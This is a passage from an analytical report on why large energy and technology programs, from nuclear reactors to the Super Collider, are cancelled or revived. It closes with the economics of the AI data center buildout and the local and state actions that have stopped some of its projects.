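Spain's seven reactors produce about 20% of its electricity. Under a timetable agreed in 2019, the two at Almaraz would close in October 2027 and October 2028, and the last of the seven by 2035. Almaraz's owners, led by Iberdrola and Endesa, asked in October 2025 to keep both running until June 2030. In 2020 the regulator had already found both fit to operate until that date, and it confirmed this in July 2026.

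The government granted the request in August. It cited the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine, and argued that the extension could protect consumers from price spikes while the country built more renewable power and storage, according to World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026). Parties to the left of the governing Socialists opposed the decision, while the conservative Popular Party and the far-right Vox supported it (El Plural's *Almaraz reabre la batalla nuclear* (2026)).

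The ministry insists that the last reactor will still close in 2035, but RTVE's *La prórroga de la central de Almaraz pone en cuestión el calendario* (2026) reports that the decision has put the whole timetable in doubt. The 2019 plan already had two other reactors closing in 2030, so Spain would now lose four of its seven that year. A future government could find that harder to accept than the gradual closures originally planned.

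### Permission to build new reactors

Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, and 94% of those voting in a 2011 referendum rejected a plan to build new ones. In September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law preparing for a return to nuclear power. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, but it does not authorize any reactors, according to the Associated Press report *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (ABC News, 2026). Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its first nuclear program. The government favors small modular reactors, which companies would largely build in factories and assemble on site. The French developer Nuward and its partners hope to have the first one in Italy by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*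 (2026).

In 2017, Swiss voters approved a nuclear phase-out that banned new reactors but allowed existing ones to run for as long as they were safe. Four still operate and supply about a third of the country's electricity. Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban on new plants (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026). Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and submitted more than 131,800. The vote will take place on February 28, 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

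Sweden had already allowed replacement reactors in 2010. In January 2024 it lifted its ten-reactor limit and began allowing reactors at new sites, and in 2025 parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for companies that build new reactors. The six reactors that closed between 1999 and 2020 will not reopen, and their owners are dismantling them.

Laws like these are easy to pass because legislators do not yet have to choose a site or find the money. Later governments could drop a promise to build reactors by 2035 as easily as Swedish governments dropped the 1980 promise to close them.

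### What a closed reactor needs to return

A new majority can quickly repeal a phase-out law, but it cannot restore a plant that workers have already dismantled. After Austria's 1978 ban, a political agreement could still have opened the Zwentendorf plant, but only until its owners sold the fuel and parts.

The same distinction applies to the American programs. Congress could legally fund another giant collider in Texas, but it would have to start over and pay most of the cost again.

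In the recent cases, the time needed to produce electricity depends heavily on the condition of the reactors.

| Reactors | Condition | Work needed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaraz I and II, Spain | Running | Safety review | Operation until June 2030 |
| Doel 4 and Tihange 3, Belgium | Running | About three months of inspection and maintenance each | Operation until 2035 |
| Maanshan 1 and 2, Taiwan | Shut since 2024 and 2025 | Safety assessments and inspections | Restart in 2028 at the earliest |
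| Italy's former reactors | Shut since 1990 or earlier | Entirely new reactors | First new reactor by 2035, if developers succeed |

Dismantling happens in stages, and each stage makes a restart more expensive. Workers first move the used fuel into a pool to cool, which leaves most of the plant intact. They then usually clean radioactive deposits out of the cooling system with chemicals and begin to cut out pumps, pipes and turbines. Once the large components are gone, a restart would mean rebuilding much of the plant.

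An intact reactor still needs a license, trained operators and fuel. The Swiss plants have licenses without an end date, and Almaraz already had a regulator's approval. Taiwan's licenses expired, so Taipower has to show that equipment designed for 40 years can last 60. Operators find other jobs or retire after a closure, which is one reason for Belgium to want Engie's staff along with its reactors. Manufacturers make fuel to order for each type of reactor, and an owner who expects to close a plant stops ordering fuel.

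The owner's wishes also matter. Almaraz's owners asked for their extension, whereas Engie had planned to leave nuclear power and agreed to stay only after the state took on much of the risk. An owner who expects to restart a plant can preserve it for years. Japanese utilities have restarted more than a dozen reactors that stood idle after Fukushima. In South Korea, which abandoned its phase-out in 2022, the regulator allowed the Kori 2 reactor to restart more than two years after its license had expired.

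High energy prices led parties in Belgium and Spain that had supported a phase-out to agree to delay it. The same price shock delayed the completion of Germany's phase-out by only three and a half months.

### Why Germany has not restarted its plants

Timing explains much of the difference between Germany and Belgium. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's last three reactors were due to close in ten months. The economy and environment ministries advised against a long extension in March 2022, arguing that new fuel would not arrive before autumn 2023. The owners had also skipped a ten-yearly safety review in 2019 because the plants were closing soon. Greens ran both ministries, and critics later accused them of overriding their own experts. The practical problems were real, but a government that wanted to keep the reactors could have started solving them that spring.

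A return has become harder every year since then. German law ended the reactors' right to generate electricity, so a restart would take an act of parliament. The Christian Democrats regained the chancellorship in 2025, but they govern with the Social Democrats, who oppose a return. The three owners, E.ON, RWE and EnBW, have also ruled out a restart. By the end of 2024 they had permits to dismantle all three plants, and they have begun the work. Even a government with a majority for nuclear power would have to find a willing operator and pay for extensive repairs, with no guarantee that the next government would let the plants run.

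### Are the reversals worth their cost?

In Belgium, critics of the takeover argue that the state would become responsible for dismantling seven reactors when only two, or perhaps three, can keep running. Carl Malbrain, a former head of the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre, reportedly advised ministers to put offshore wind first. The uncertainty also makes planning harder for the grid operator, which has to plan its investments for 2028 to 2038 without knowing which reactors will be connected.

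Supporters can point to the price of electricity. Belgium guarantees the company that owns Doel 4 and Tihange 3 just over €90 per megawatt-hour. The government pays the company the difference when the market price is lower and receives the difference when it is higher. The government paid €44.6 million in 2025 but received €23.9 million in the first quarter of 2026. Market prices then averaged €174 in October. The two reactors produce about 49,000 megawatt-hours a day at full output, so a year at that price would bring the government roughly €1.5 billion. Prices are unlikely to stay so high for long, but swings of this size help explain why the two sides struggle to agree on what the reactors are worth.

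Opponents elsewhere argue that nuclear power takes money and attention away from renewables. The Swiss campaign against lifting the ban also warns of dependence on foreign energy, presumably because the country would have to import its uranium. Supporters reply that lifting the ban would only let the authorities consider a specific project and would not commit anyone to building a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). That reply answers the complaint about cost better than the one about renewables, since investors in wind and solar may hesitate if they expect a large new competitor. In Spain, the nuclear industry's lobby group cites the government's finding that the Almaraz extension does not endanger the country's renewable targets.

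The cost objection is much stronger against new reactors than against extensions. By industry estimates, a 300-megawatt small modular reactor would cost €3 billion to €6 billion, before grid connections and other infrastructure. If it ran 90% of the time for 40 years and investors wanted a 7% return, construction alone would add about €95 to €190 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Belgium's guaranteed price for its existing reactors is at the bottom of that range, and that price also has to cover fuel and staff.

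Michele Governatori of ECCO, an Italian climate think tank, expects the new Italian law mainly to show how few private investors are interested. Supporters think building the reactors in factories will lower the price, but no company in Europe has yet run such reactors commercially on a large enough scale to test this.

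## Which political conditions the cancelled programs shared

Some of these programs were years from completion when they ended, while others needed only fuel and permission to start. The table lists the main decisions by date. It leaves out money figures for Sweden, Italy and Germany because many of their plants were already earning revenue.

| Program and year of decision | Spent | Cost to complete | Sunk share | Who paid | Who could stop it | Trigger | Later undone? |
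|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic transport, 1971 | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion for two prototypes; $3.4 billion to $5.4 billion to reach production | 67%; 13% to 19% | Taxpayers | Congress | 1970 elections, weak economy | No |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | 8 billion schillings | Almost nothing | Nearly 100% | Energy companies | Voters, parliament | Referendum | No |
| Sweden, 1980 | – | – | – | Power companies | Parliament | Three Mile Island, referendum | Yes, in stages |
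| Clinch River, 1983 | $1.7 billion | $2.5 billion | 40% | Taxpayers, utilities | Congress | Costly rescue plan | No |
| Italy, 1987 | – | – | – | State electricity company | Voters, government | Chernobyl, referendum | Partly, by a 2026 law |
| Shoreham, 1989 | $5.6 billion | Almost nothing | Nearly 100% | Customers, shareholders | New York State | Chernobyl, a hurricane, LILCO's finances | No |
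| Kalkar, 1991 | 7 billion marks | Very little | Nearly 100% | Taxpayers, power companies | State and federal governments | Chernobyl, weak demand | No |
| Super Collider, 1993 | $2 billion | $9 billion | 18% | Federal taxpayers, Texas | Congress | Budget deficit | No |
| Germany, 2011 | – | – | – | Power companies | Parliament | Fukushima, state election | No |

When the Super Collider was cancelled, $2 billion of its $11 billion cost had been spent, or 18%. Shoreham had already cost $5.6 billion, nearly 100% of its total. If past spending protected a program in proportion to its size, Shoreham should have been much safer than the collider, but both ended.

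The share of a project's cost already spent did affect which arguments opponents could use. The collider's opponents could offer the House $9 billion in savings. Closing Shoreham added $965 million to customers' costs, so its opponents had to persuade people that running the plant would be dangerous. The other single projects followed the same pattern. Cost was a main argument against the supersonic transport and Clinch River, which still needed large sums, while safety was the main argument against Zwentendorf and Kalkar, which were finished. However, all three finished plants were nuclear, so people might not turn against other kinds of finished plant as readily.

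None of the six single projects has been revived, but several governments have weakened or repealed their phase-outs, because changing a law is easier than rebuilding a dismantled plant.

### Cohen and Noll's six programs

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) is the best-known American study of large technology programs. It contains case histories of six federal programs, some that lasted and some that ended: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, photovoltaics (electricity from sunlight) and synthetic fuels. Only the satellite program proved worthwhile when judged by costs and benefits.

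Linda Cohen told Michaud that photovoltaics had also succeeded as technology, though it had not yet produced a large industry. She called the other four programs failures. In her view, a development program spends money to learn whether something will work, and it fails if officials get bad news and do not change course, not because it never makes money. Clinch River was her main example.

Synthetic fuels were an even worse investment. In *A New Technology Policy for the United States?*, Weidenbaum puts the government's loss at $3 billion and quotes Cohen and Noll's verdict that the program "had a quality of madness to it". Official studies had estimated that the program's costs would exceed its benefits by billions of dollars. Cohen told Michaud that funding for alternative energy dropped only when oil became cheap and politicians lost interest.

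According to the Cato Institute's summary of the book, politicians have incentives to use technology programs, like other spending, to reward constituents. Researchers respond by proposing large projects. Cohen said that people with small projects do not expect to last long, so they seek stability by making a project large enough to become "a monster in its own right".

The Super Collider was cancelled despite its size, and how widely a program's money is spread may matter more. *NASA Funding in Congress* (Machay and Steinberg, 2020) analyzes five House votes and argues that members vote on space policy according to their constituents' economic interests. *Congress, Constituency, And Jobs* (Handberg, 2001) uses the same idea to explain why the space station survived and the collider did not. Handberg adds that a cap on discretionary spending in the early 1990s left Congress unable to fund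 every program, which put those with weak support at much greater risk.

Of the four programs Cohen called failures, only the space shuttle lasted. It first flew in April 1981, three years late. According to *The space shuttle program* (Banks, 1991), development cost 30% more than the original estimate, and the average flight in the first three years cost 120% more. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA resumed flights in 1988 and continued them until 2011.

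Congress's refusal to fund the supersonic transport in 1971 may have made the space shuttle easier to approve. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the shuttle's origins, argues that the close votes in Congress that year on the supersonic transport and another airliner, the Lockheed L-1011, changed the politics of aerospace. The industry had suffered enough to lose some of its reputation for receiving government money it didn't deserve, and Washington was more willing to help it.

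The shuttle's worst overrun, in cost per flight, also came at a convenient time for NASA, because nobody could measure it until the shuttle was flying. Development costs rose by 30%, which was small compared with Clinch River's tenfold rise. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Politics of Space* attributes NASA's unrealistic promises to "buying in", which means deliberately underestimating a program's cost and overestimating its payoff. It argues that no shuttle built with existing technology could have been as cheap and reliable as NASA promised.

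According to Cohen, NASA also paid for the shuttle's overruns by cutting space science, so scientists bore much of the cost and Congress faced fewer requests for more money. Once the shuttle was flying, the United States had no other way to put astronauts into orbit, so cancelling it would have meant giving up human spaceflight for years.

Political support for the space shuttle outlasted the program. After President Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, the shuttle's planned successor, Congress ordered NASA in 2010 to build a large rocket from shuttle components. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2011) blames the order on concern about jobs in places like Florida, Alabama and Utah, and complains that the rocket had no missions.

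### Why the V.C. Summer reactors were different

A cancellation can be called political if the owner would have continued had public officials allowed it, as LILCO would have at Shoreham. Other projects end because their owners no longer want to pay for them. The owners of two half-built reactors at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina chose to stop in 2017, after spending about $9 billion.

SCANA, the parent company of the state's main electric utility, held 55% of the project, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper held 45%. Welton and Harrison's *Lessons in Climate Derisking* describes the 2007 state law that persuaded SCANA to build. The law let SCANA charge customers for financing during construction. Once regulators had approved the plant, they could not reconsider whether it was a prudent investment. If SCANA later had good reason to abandon it, customers would still have to pay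 the approved costs.

In 2008 the reactors' owners expected to spend about $10 billion. Between then and 2015, regulators unanimously approved 14 rate increases for SCANA, seven of which helped pay for the reactors. Meanwhile, demand for electricity stayed flat and natural gas became much cheaper. In March 2017 Westinghouse, the reactors' designer and main contractor, filed for bankruptcy, and estimates of the cost of finishing reached $19 billion. The owners had already spent 47% of the total if that figure covered the whole project, or 32% if it covered only the remaining work.

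Santee Cooper's board voted on July 31, 2017, to stop construction, and SCANA could not continue alone. About 5,000 people lost their jobs, according to Atomic Insights' *Tragic day in South Carolina as 5,000 people lose their jobs*. The pro-nuclear blog blames the cancellation on cheap gas, a late federal safety rule that forced engineers to redesign the reactor, and doubts about whether Congress would extend a tax credit for new reactors. Congress did not extend the credit's deadline until 2018.

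No regulator, legislature or court had ordered the owners to stop. About 1,350 people had written to the regulators in 2016, but they were objecting to further rate increases. Welton and Harrison argue that the law's guarantees created a group of interested parties who kept pushing for nuclear investment long after investors in competitive electricity markets would have left. If so, politics delayed the cancellation, though the guarantees may also have made it easier to abandon the project in the end. SCANA could ask regulators for $4.9 billion for an unfinished plant, whereas LILCO had needed to open Shoreham to recover its money.

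That request ran into trouble when the governor obtained a 2016 consultant's report that found the project had "no legitimate construction schedule". SCANA had withheld those details from regulators. Federal courts later convicted former executives of fraud, and Santee Cooper passed its debt on to its customers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *SC Nuclear Summit focuses on V.C. Summer* (2025).

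A nearly identical project at Vogtle in Georgia, with the same reactor design, survived the same bankruptcy. Its estimated cost had almost doubled by 2018, from $14 billion to $27 billion, and the owners' contract then required all of them to vote on whether to continue. Several hesitated, but they agreed to go on in return for new cost controls. The second reactor came online in 2024, by which time the total cost had reached $35 billion.

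Vogtle and V.C. Summer had such similar overruns that cost alone cannot explain why only Summer was cancelled. Vogtle's owners had some advantages. The federal government eventually guaranteed $12 billion of their loans, and Vogtle was the only one of 17 early applicants to complete such a deal. Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, paid them $3.7 billion to leave its contract, compared with $2.2 billion for Summer's owners. Georgia's legislature had also largely exempted the biggest industrial and commercial customers from the early charges, which removed the most powerful opponents of the state's financing law.

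V.C. Summer may yet be finished. Santee Cooper maintained the equipment for eight years, and in December 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement with the investment firm Brookfield. Santee Cooper would receive $2.7 billion if Brookfield commits to building, and would aim to own 25% of the completed reactors. The payment would remove the same amount of debt from customers' power bills, according to News From The States. It would also recover part of the original $9 billion, so that part would not be a sunk cost.

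Santee Cooper reports that Brookfield has met its first milestones and plans to make a final decision in the first quarter of 2028. Brookfield has chosen a developer, The Nuclear Company, to manage construction, but the project still needs regulatory approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company target VC Summer project*. The two reactors are also missing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*, the federal list of companies licensed to build and run new reactors.

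### Testing nine conditions

A condition looks necessary if no program was cancelled without it, and sufficient if no program survived with it. For each condition, the table lists one program that was cancelled without it and one that survived with it, where such programs exist.

| Condition | Ended without it | Survived with it |
|---|---|---|
| A recurring veto point | Zwentendorf | Space shuttle |
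| Benefits confined to one place | Clinch River | Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway |
| An alliance across parties | Germany's 2002 exit, until 2010 | Space station |
| A harm people could feel or picture | Super Collider | Concorde |
| A weakened original purpose | Germany's reactors | Space station |
| Experts divided in public | None | Vogtle |
| An available substitute | None | Vogtle |
| A way to spread the losses | Germany in 2011 | Vogtle |
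| A shock or election | Clinch River | Sweden's reactors |

Three of these conditions look necessary for ending a program: a veto point that opponents could use, a substitute for whatever the program would have provided, and public disagreement among experts. None of the conditions was enough to end a program by itself.

Some kind of veto point is necessary almost by definition, since someone must have the power to stop the program. A single vote can be enough, as with the referendum that stopped Zwentendorf. But yearly votes are especially dangerous for a program because its supporters have to win every time. If a program has a 90% chance of surviving each vote, and the votes are independent, its chance of surviving ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In practice, losing one vote may not end a program. The House voted against Clinch River in 1982 and the Super Collider in 1992, but the Senate kept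 both going for another year.

The cancelled programs had substitutes, which did not have to be as good. Airlines had ordinary jets, utilities had cheap uranium, Long Island had enough power stations, and particle physicists had CERN. Germany had coal, imports and a growing supply of renewable power. The recent reversals in Belgium and Spain also support the idea that substitutes matter, because both governments kept reactors open when the alternatives became expensive or unreliable. However, Vogtle's owners continued even though gas was cheap, so a good substitute does not guarantee cancellation.

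Cancelling a program in Congress took votes from both parties, at least for the two American programs whose final Senate votes are known by party. Neither the supersonic transport nor Clinch River would have lost without Republican votes. The attempts to end Clinch River were also bipartisan. Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the 1982 House amendment to remove all its funding (League of Conservation Voters, 1982). Environmentalists and fiscal conservatives had little ideology in common, which fits poorly with DeLeon's view that ideology is the most important reason for ending programs.

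In a parliamentary system, a governing coalition can close nuclear plants without the opposition's support, but a later government may reverse the decision. Germany's Social Democrats and Greens passed a nuclear phase-out in 2002, and the next government without either party extended the reactors' lives. Austria's parliament voted unanimously to ban nuclear power, and the ban has survived. Agreement among parties doesn't always make a decision last, though. Every option in Sweden's 1980 referendum included a phase-out, but later governments abandoned the deadline.

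Most programs that ended had lost much of their original purpose. Clinch River, Shoreham and Kalkar had been justified by forecasts of electricity demand or uranium prices that proved wrong. Cohen and Noll explain in *Privatizing Public Research* that national security had been the dominant theme of American research funding since the Second World War. The end of the Cold War left the Super Collider's supporters looking for another justification. The loss of a program's original purpose probably helps its opponents, but the effect can take years, and supporters can find new reasons to continue, as the space station's did.

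Harms that people could feel or picture drew in opponents who paid no attention to budgets. Sonic booms broke windows, and Long Island residents could imagine being stuck in traffic during a nuclear accident. Every program in the table that voters or local officials helped to stop posed such a danger. Congress ended the Super Collider even though it threatened almost nobody outside the small area the government had cleared for it.

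Shocks and elections mainly affected when programs were cancelled. Fukushima hastened Germany's exit from nuclear power but did not lead France or Britain to follow. Clinch River lost its last vote without any new accident or national crisis, and Austrians rejected Zwentendorf almost five months before Three Mile Island.

A way to spread the losses matters most when a private owner can resist cancellation. LILCO gave up Shoreham once the state let it keep charging customers for the plant. In the congressional cases, taxpayers already bore most of the cost, so Congress could cancel the programs first and compensate contractors afterward.

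Making industry share the cost overruns might have ended Clinch River sooner. In 1977 the House rejected, by 206 votes to 196, an amendment that would have made industry pay at least half of any overruns above $2.5 billion (League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977)). Under the 1983 estimate of $4.1 billion, that rule would have cost the utilities about $800 million, more than twice what they had agreed to pay, and given them a strong reason to want the project stopped.

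Experts publicly disagreed about every cancelled program, but they also disagree about most large projects, so their disagreement does little to predict cancellation. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted against Vogtle's license over post-Fukushima safety concerns, but the commission approved it. Public disagreement does make it easier for politicians to oppose a program, and supporters have sometimes taken it seriously enough to attack the experts. *The Supersonic Transport* quotes a defender of the program who likened the campaign against it to Nazi propaganda and found it "frightening" that so many prominent scientists had lent their names to it. Still, the House continued to fund the Super Collider for years while physicists criticized it.

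The Super Collider's benefits were confined to one place, which explains its cancellation well but does not explain cancellations in general. Clinch River was cancelled even though it had contractors all over the country. The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway mostly benefited a few southern states, yet Congress funded it to completion.

### How far to trust the comparison

The table includes only decisions that went against a program, so a condition that all nine share may be just as common among programs that survived. Nobody has a complete list of the surviving programs, and historians tend to write about dramatic cancellations rather than projects that went over budget and opened with little notice.

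With only nine cases, the programs could also share some conditions by chance. Suppose each of the nine conditions is present in 80% of all large programs, cancelled or not, and occurs independently of the others. The chance that a particular condition appears in all nine cases is 0.8^9, or 13%, and the chance that at least one condition does is 73%. If each condition is present in 90% of programs, three or four should appear in all nine cases by chance. An available substitute and divided experts could easily be that common among large programs.

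The cases are not independent either, since seven of the nine involve nuclear power and Chernobyl contributed to three of them. The conditions are also partly a product of hindsight, because people who know that a program ended can usually find a weakened purpose or a harm that someone could picture. A fairer test would be to score programs on these conditions before their fate was decided.

Comparing similar programs with different outcomes avoids some of these problems. Sonic booms were a problem for both the Concorde and the American supersonic transport, but a treaty made it hard for Britain or France to leave the Concorde program. CERN's collider went far over budget but, unlike the Super Collider, never faced an annual vote in a single parliament. V.C. Summer and Vogtle differed mainly in their owners' finances, while the space station and the Super Collider differed mainly in how widely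 their jobs and contracts were spread. Each pair also differs in other ways, but two of the four suggest that the veto point mattered, so that condition has the strongest evidence.

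## The AI data center buildout and the projects stopped so far

The AI buildout is the construction of data centers, power supply and chip capacity for artificial intelligence since about 2023. The four biggest builders, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spend the Super Collider's entire estimated cost, adjusted for inflation, in less than two weeks. The buildout consists of many separate projects rather than a single program, and nearly all the money is private. Local governments, states and courts have stopped or delayed dozens of these projects, usually before construction began.

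### Spending and debt

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four companies' capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and they have raised their full-year forecasts since January.

| Company | January forecast for 2026, in billions of dollars | October forecast for 2026, in billions of dollars |
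|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 115 to 135 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | about 140 | 170 |
| Total | about 640 | 720 to 740 |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier. Not all of it is for AI. In the third quarter, about $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion went to its cloud computing business and the rest to things like warehouses. Several of the companies have told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

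Until recently these companies could pay for new data centers out of their profits, but that is becoming harder. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

They have borrowed to make up the difference. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that hyperscalers with good credit ratings issued about $240 billion of debt between September 2025 and May 2026. The three largest also owed $209 billion on current leases and had signed another $379 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

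Some of the cost falls on outside investors. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that should cost a combined $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion and then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029.

The companies are building partly to meet demand already under contract. Lichtenberg reports that the three largest added roughly $700 billion of contracted future revenue in two quarters. But some of that demand comes from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ability to pay depends on their continued growth.

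### Capacity built, under construction and announced

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is a little more than Shoreham would have produced. The available counts cover different places and dates, so they cannot be added together, but they show how much of the buildout is still only planned.

| Stage | Gigawatts | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
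| Built | 10.9 | Main US markets, mid-2026 |
| Due to open in 2026 | 16 | Worldwide, as of February 2026 |
| Of those 16, under construction | 5 | Worldwide, as of February 2026 |
| Planned in the United States | about 250 | Implied by BloombergNEF's figures, August 2026 |
| Requested from the Texas grid | 474 | Connection requests, August 2026 |

The first figure comes from the property company CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of the space was vacant, even though construction was at a record level. A vacancy rate describes rental space, so the total probably leaves out much of what the hyperscalers own.

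The worldwide figures are from the research firm Sightline Climate. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 had not disclosed how they would get their power. A large data center usually takes more than a year to switch on after it gets its permits, so much of the 11 gigawatts not yet under construction was very unlikely to open on time. In 2025, 26% of 110 projects had fallen behind schedule. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) again warned that half of the year's capacity could be late.

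The 474 gigawatts of connection requests in Texas, reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026), is roughly five times the record peak demand on the state's main grid. Builders could not use all of it. A developer can request a connection long before it has customers or financing, and may ask in several places for a project it intends to build only once. Cancelling such a request may cost the developer very little.

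### What is sunk and what is only promised

Chips lose their value much faster than buildings. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a site in those proportions and depreciates the servers evenly over six years and the rest over 20.

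| Years after opening | Servers and networking, in billions of dollars | Buildings and power equipment, in billions of dollars | Total, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

After six years the owner has written off three-quarters of the investment, and replacing the equipment would cost another $6.5 billion at the original prices. A finished nuclear plant can run for decades on its original reactor, but a data center's owner has to decide every few years whether to spend most of the original investment again. Governments that wanted to shrink the AI industry could therefore let existing sites run and restrict the replacement of their chips, although old chips may keep working long after they are fully written off.

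Six years is an accounting assumption, and the equipment could lose value faster or slower than that. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was developing so quickly. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so owners have a reason to replace old ones where power is scarce. But old chips can still earn money as long as demand for computing exceeds supply.

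The owner of a stopped site may also recover much of what they spent. They can move chips to another data center or redirect an order before delivery. Other customers can use new power lines and substations, just as the battery installation at Shoreham will use the old plant's substation. The building is harder to reuse because its owner has paid for far more power and cooling than an ordinary warehouse needs.

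These assets would be worth much less if governments closed data centers everywhere, because the most likely buyers of secondhand chips would be closing too. But with so little vacant space, a ban on new construction alone would probably make existing data centers more valuable, and their owners might not mind it very much.

The big four and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). By comparison, Fitzgerald puts the big four's capital spending over their entire history at just over $2 trillion. At the end of September, Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. That is about eight times what it had spent on capital projects so far in 2026.

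None of this $3 trillion is sunk yet, but the companies might owe penalties if they broke the contracts. How binding the commitments are depends on terms that are mostly private. Spending forecasts bind the companies much less. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Individual sites have a sunk share, but the buildout as a whole does not, because it has no fixed end point or total cost. A project waiting for its zoning permit may have a sunk share of 1% or 2%, while a site whose owner is installing the last servers is close to 100%.

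### How many projects have been stopped

News reports mostly rely on counts by Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It looks for projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed and adds up their announced value. The 2025 figures come from Lichtenberg, the first-quarter 2026 figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

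| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

These figures are the planned values of the projects. When a developer abandons a $5 billion proposal at the zoning stage, the total rises by $5 billion, though the developer may have lost only what it spent on lawyers, engineers and land options.

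The counts also combine delays with cancellations. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years in which opponents blocked projects worth $18 billion, only 28% of the total, and delayed others worth $46 billion. If that share held in the first quarter of 2026, the blocked projects would have been worth about $37 billion. The share may well have changed, because local governments have since become much more willing to reject projects.

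Fewer projects have been cancelled outright, but the count has risen quickly. The publication Heatmap found that local opposition led to two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Lichtenberg reports more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven projects in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and stopped four more through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

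Opposition to data centers may be leveling off. Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*), but its next report listed only ten more. The value of disrupted projects fell by nearly half between the first and second quarters. Even so, the second-quarter disruptions amounted to more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

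Lichtenberg estimates that the blocked projects equal 8% to 20% of one year's capital spending. The upper figure probably overstates the effect on the companies, because it compares projects that would take years to build with a single year's spending, and because a company refused in one county can often build in another. In May, the credit rating agency Moody's considered the semiconductor shortage a more pressing limit on construction than local opposition.

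### The Texas grid pause

The largest single stop came on August 3, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, paused new data center connections to the state's main grid and ordered an audit of every data center waiting for one. Owners had to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community, or the state could deny them access to the grid, according to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

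The pause came as the grid operator, ERCOT, was about to review the first group of projects under a new process for very large customers. BloombergNEF analysts estimated that the pause affected 49.8 gigawatts, about 20% of all planned data center capacity in the United States (Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). They thought the delay could cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, far less than the billions of dollars it costs to build one.

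Within a week, several operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had promised to meet Abbott's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). This suggests they saw the audit as a condition for building in Texas and did not expect the state to turn them away. The audit may help serious developers by removing speculative requests from the queue ahead of them.

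ERCOT said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). In mid-September it was planning to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). The pause is a delay, and would amount to a cancellation only if the state went on to refuse a large number of projects. It shows that one governor can hold up a fifth of the country's planned data center capacity without a legislative vote.

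### State and local moratoria

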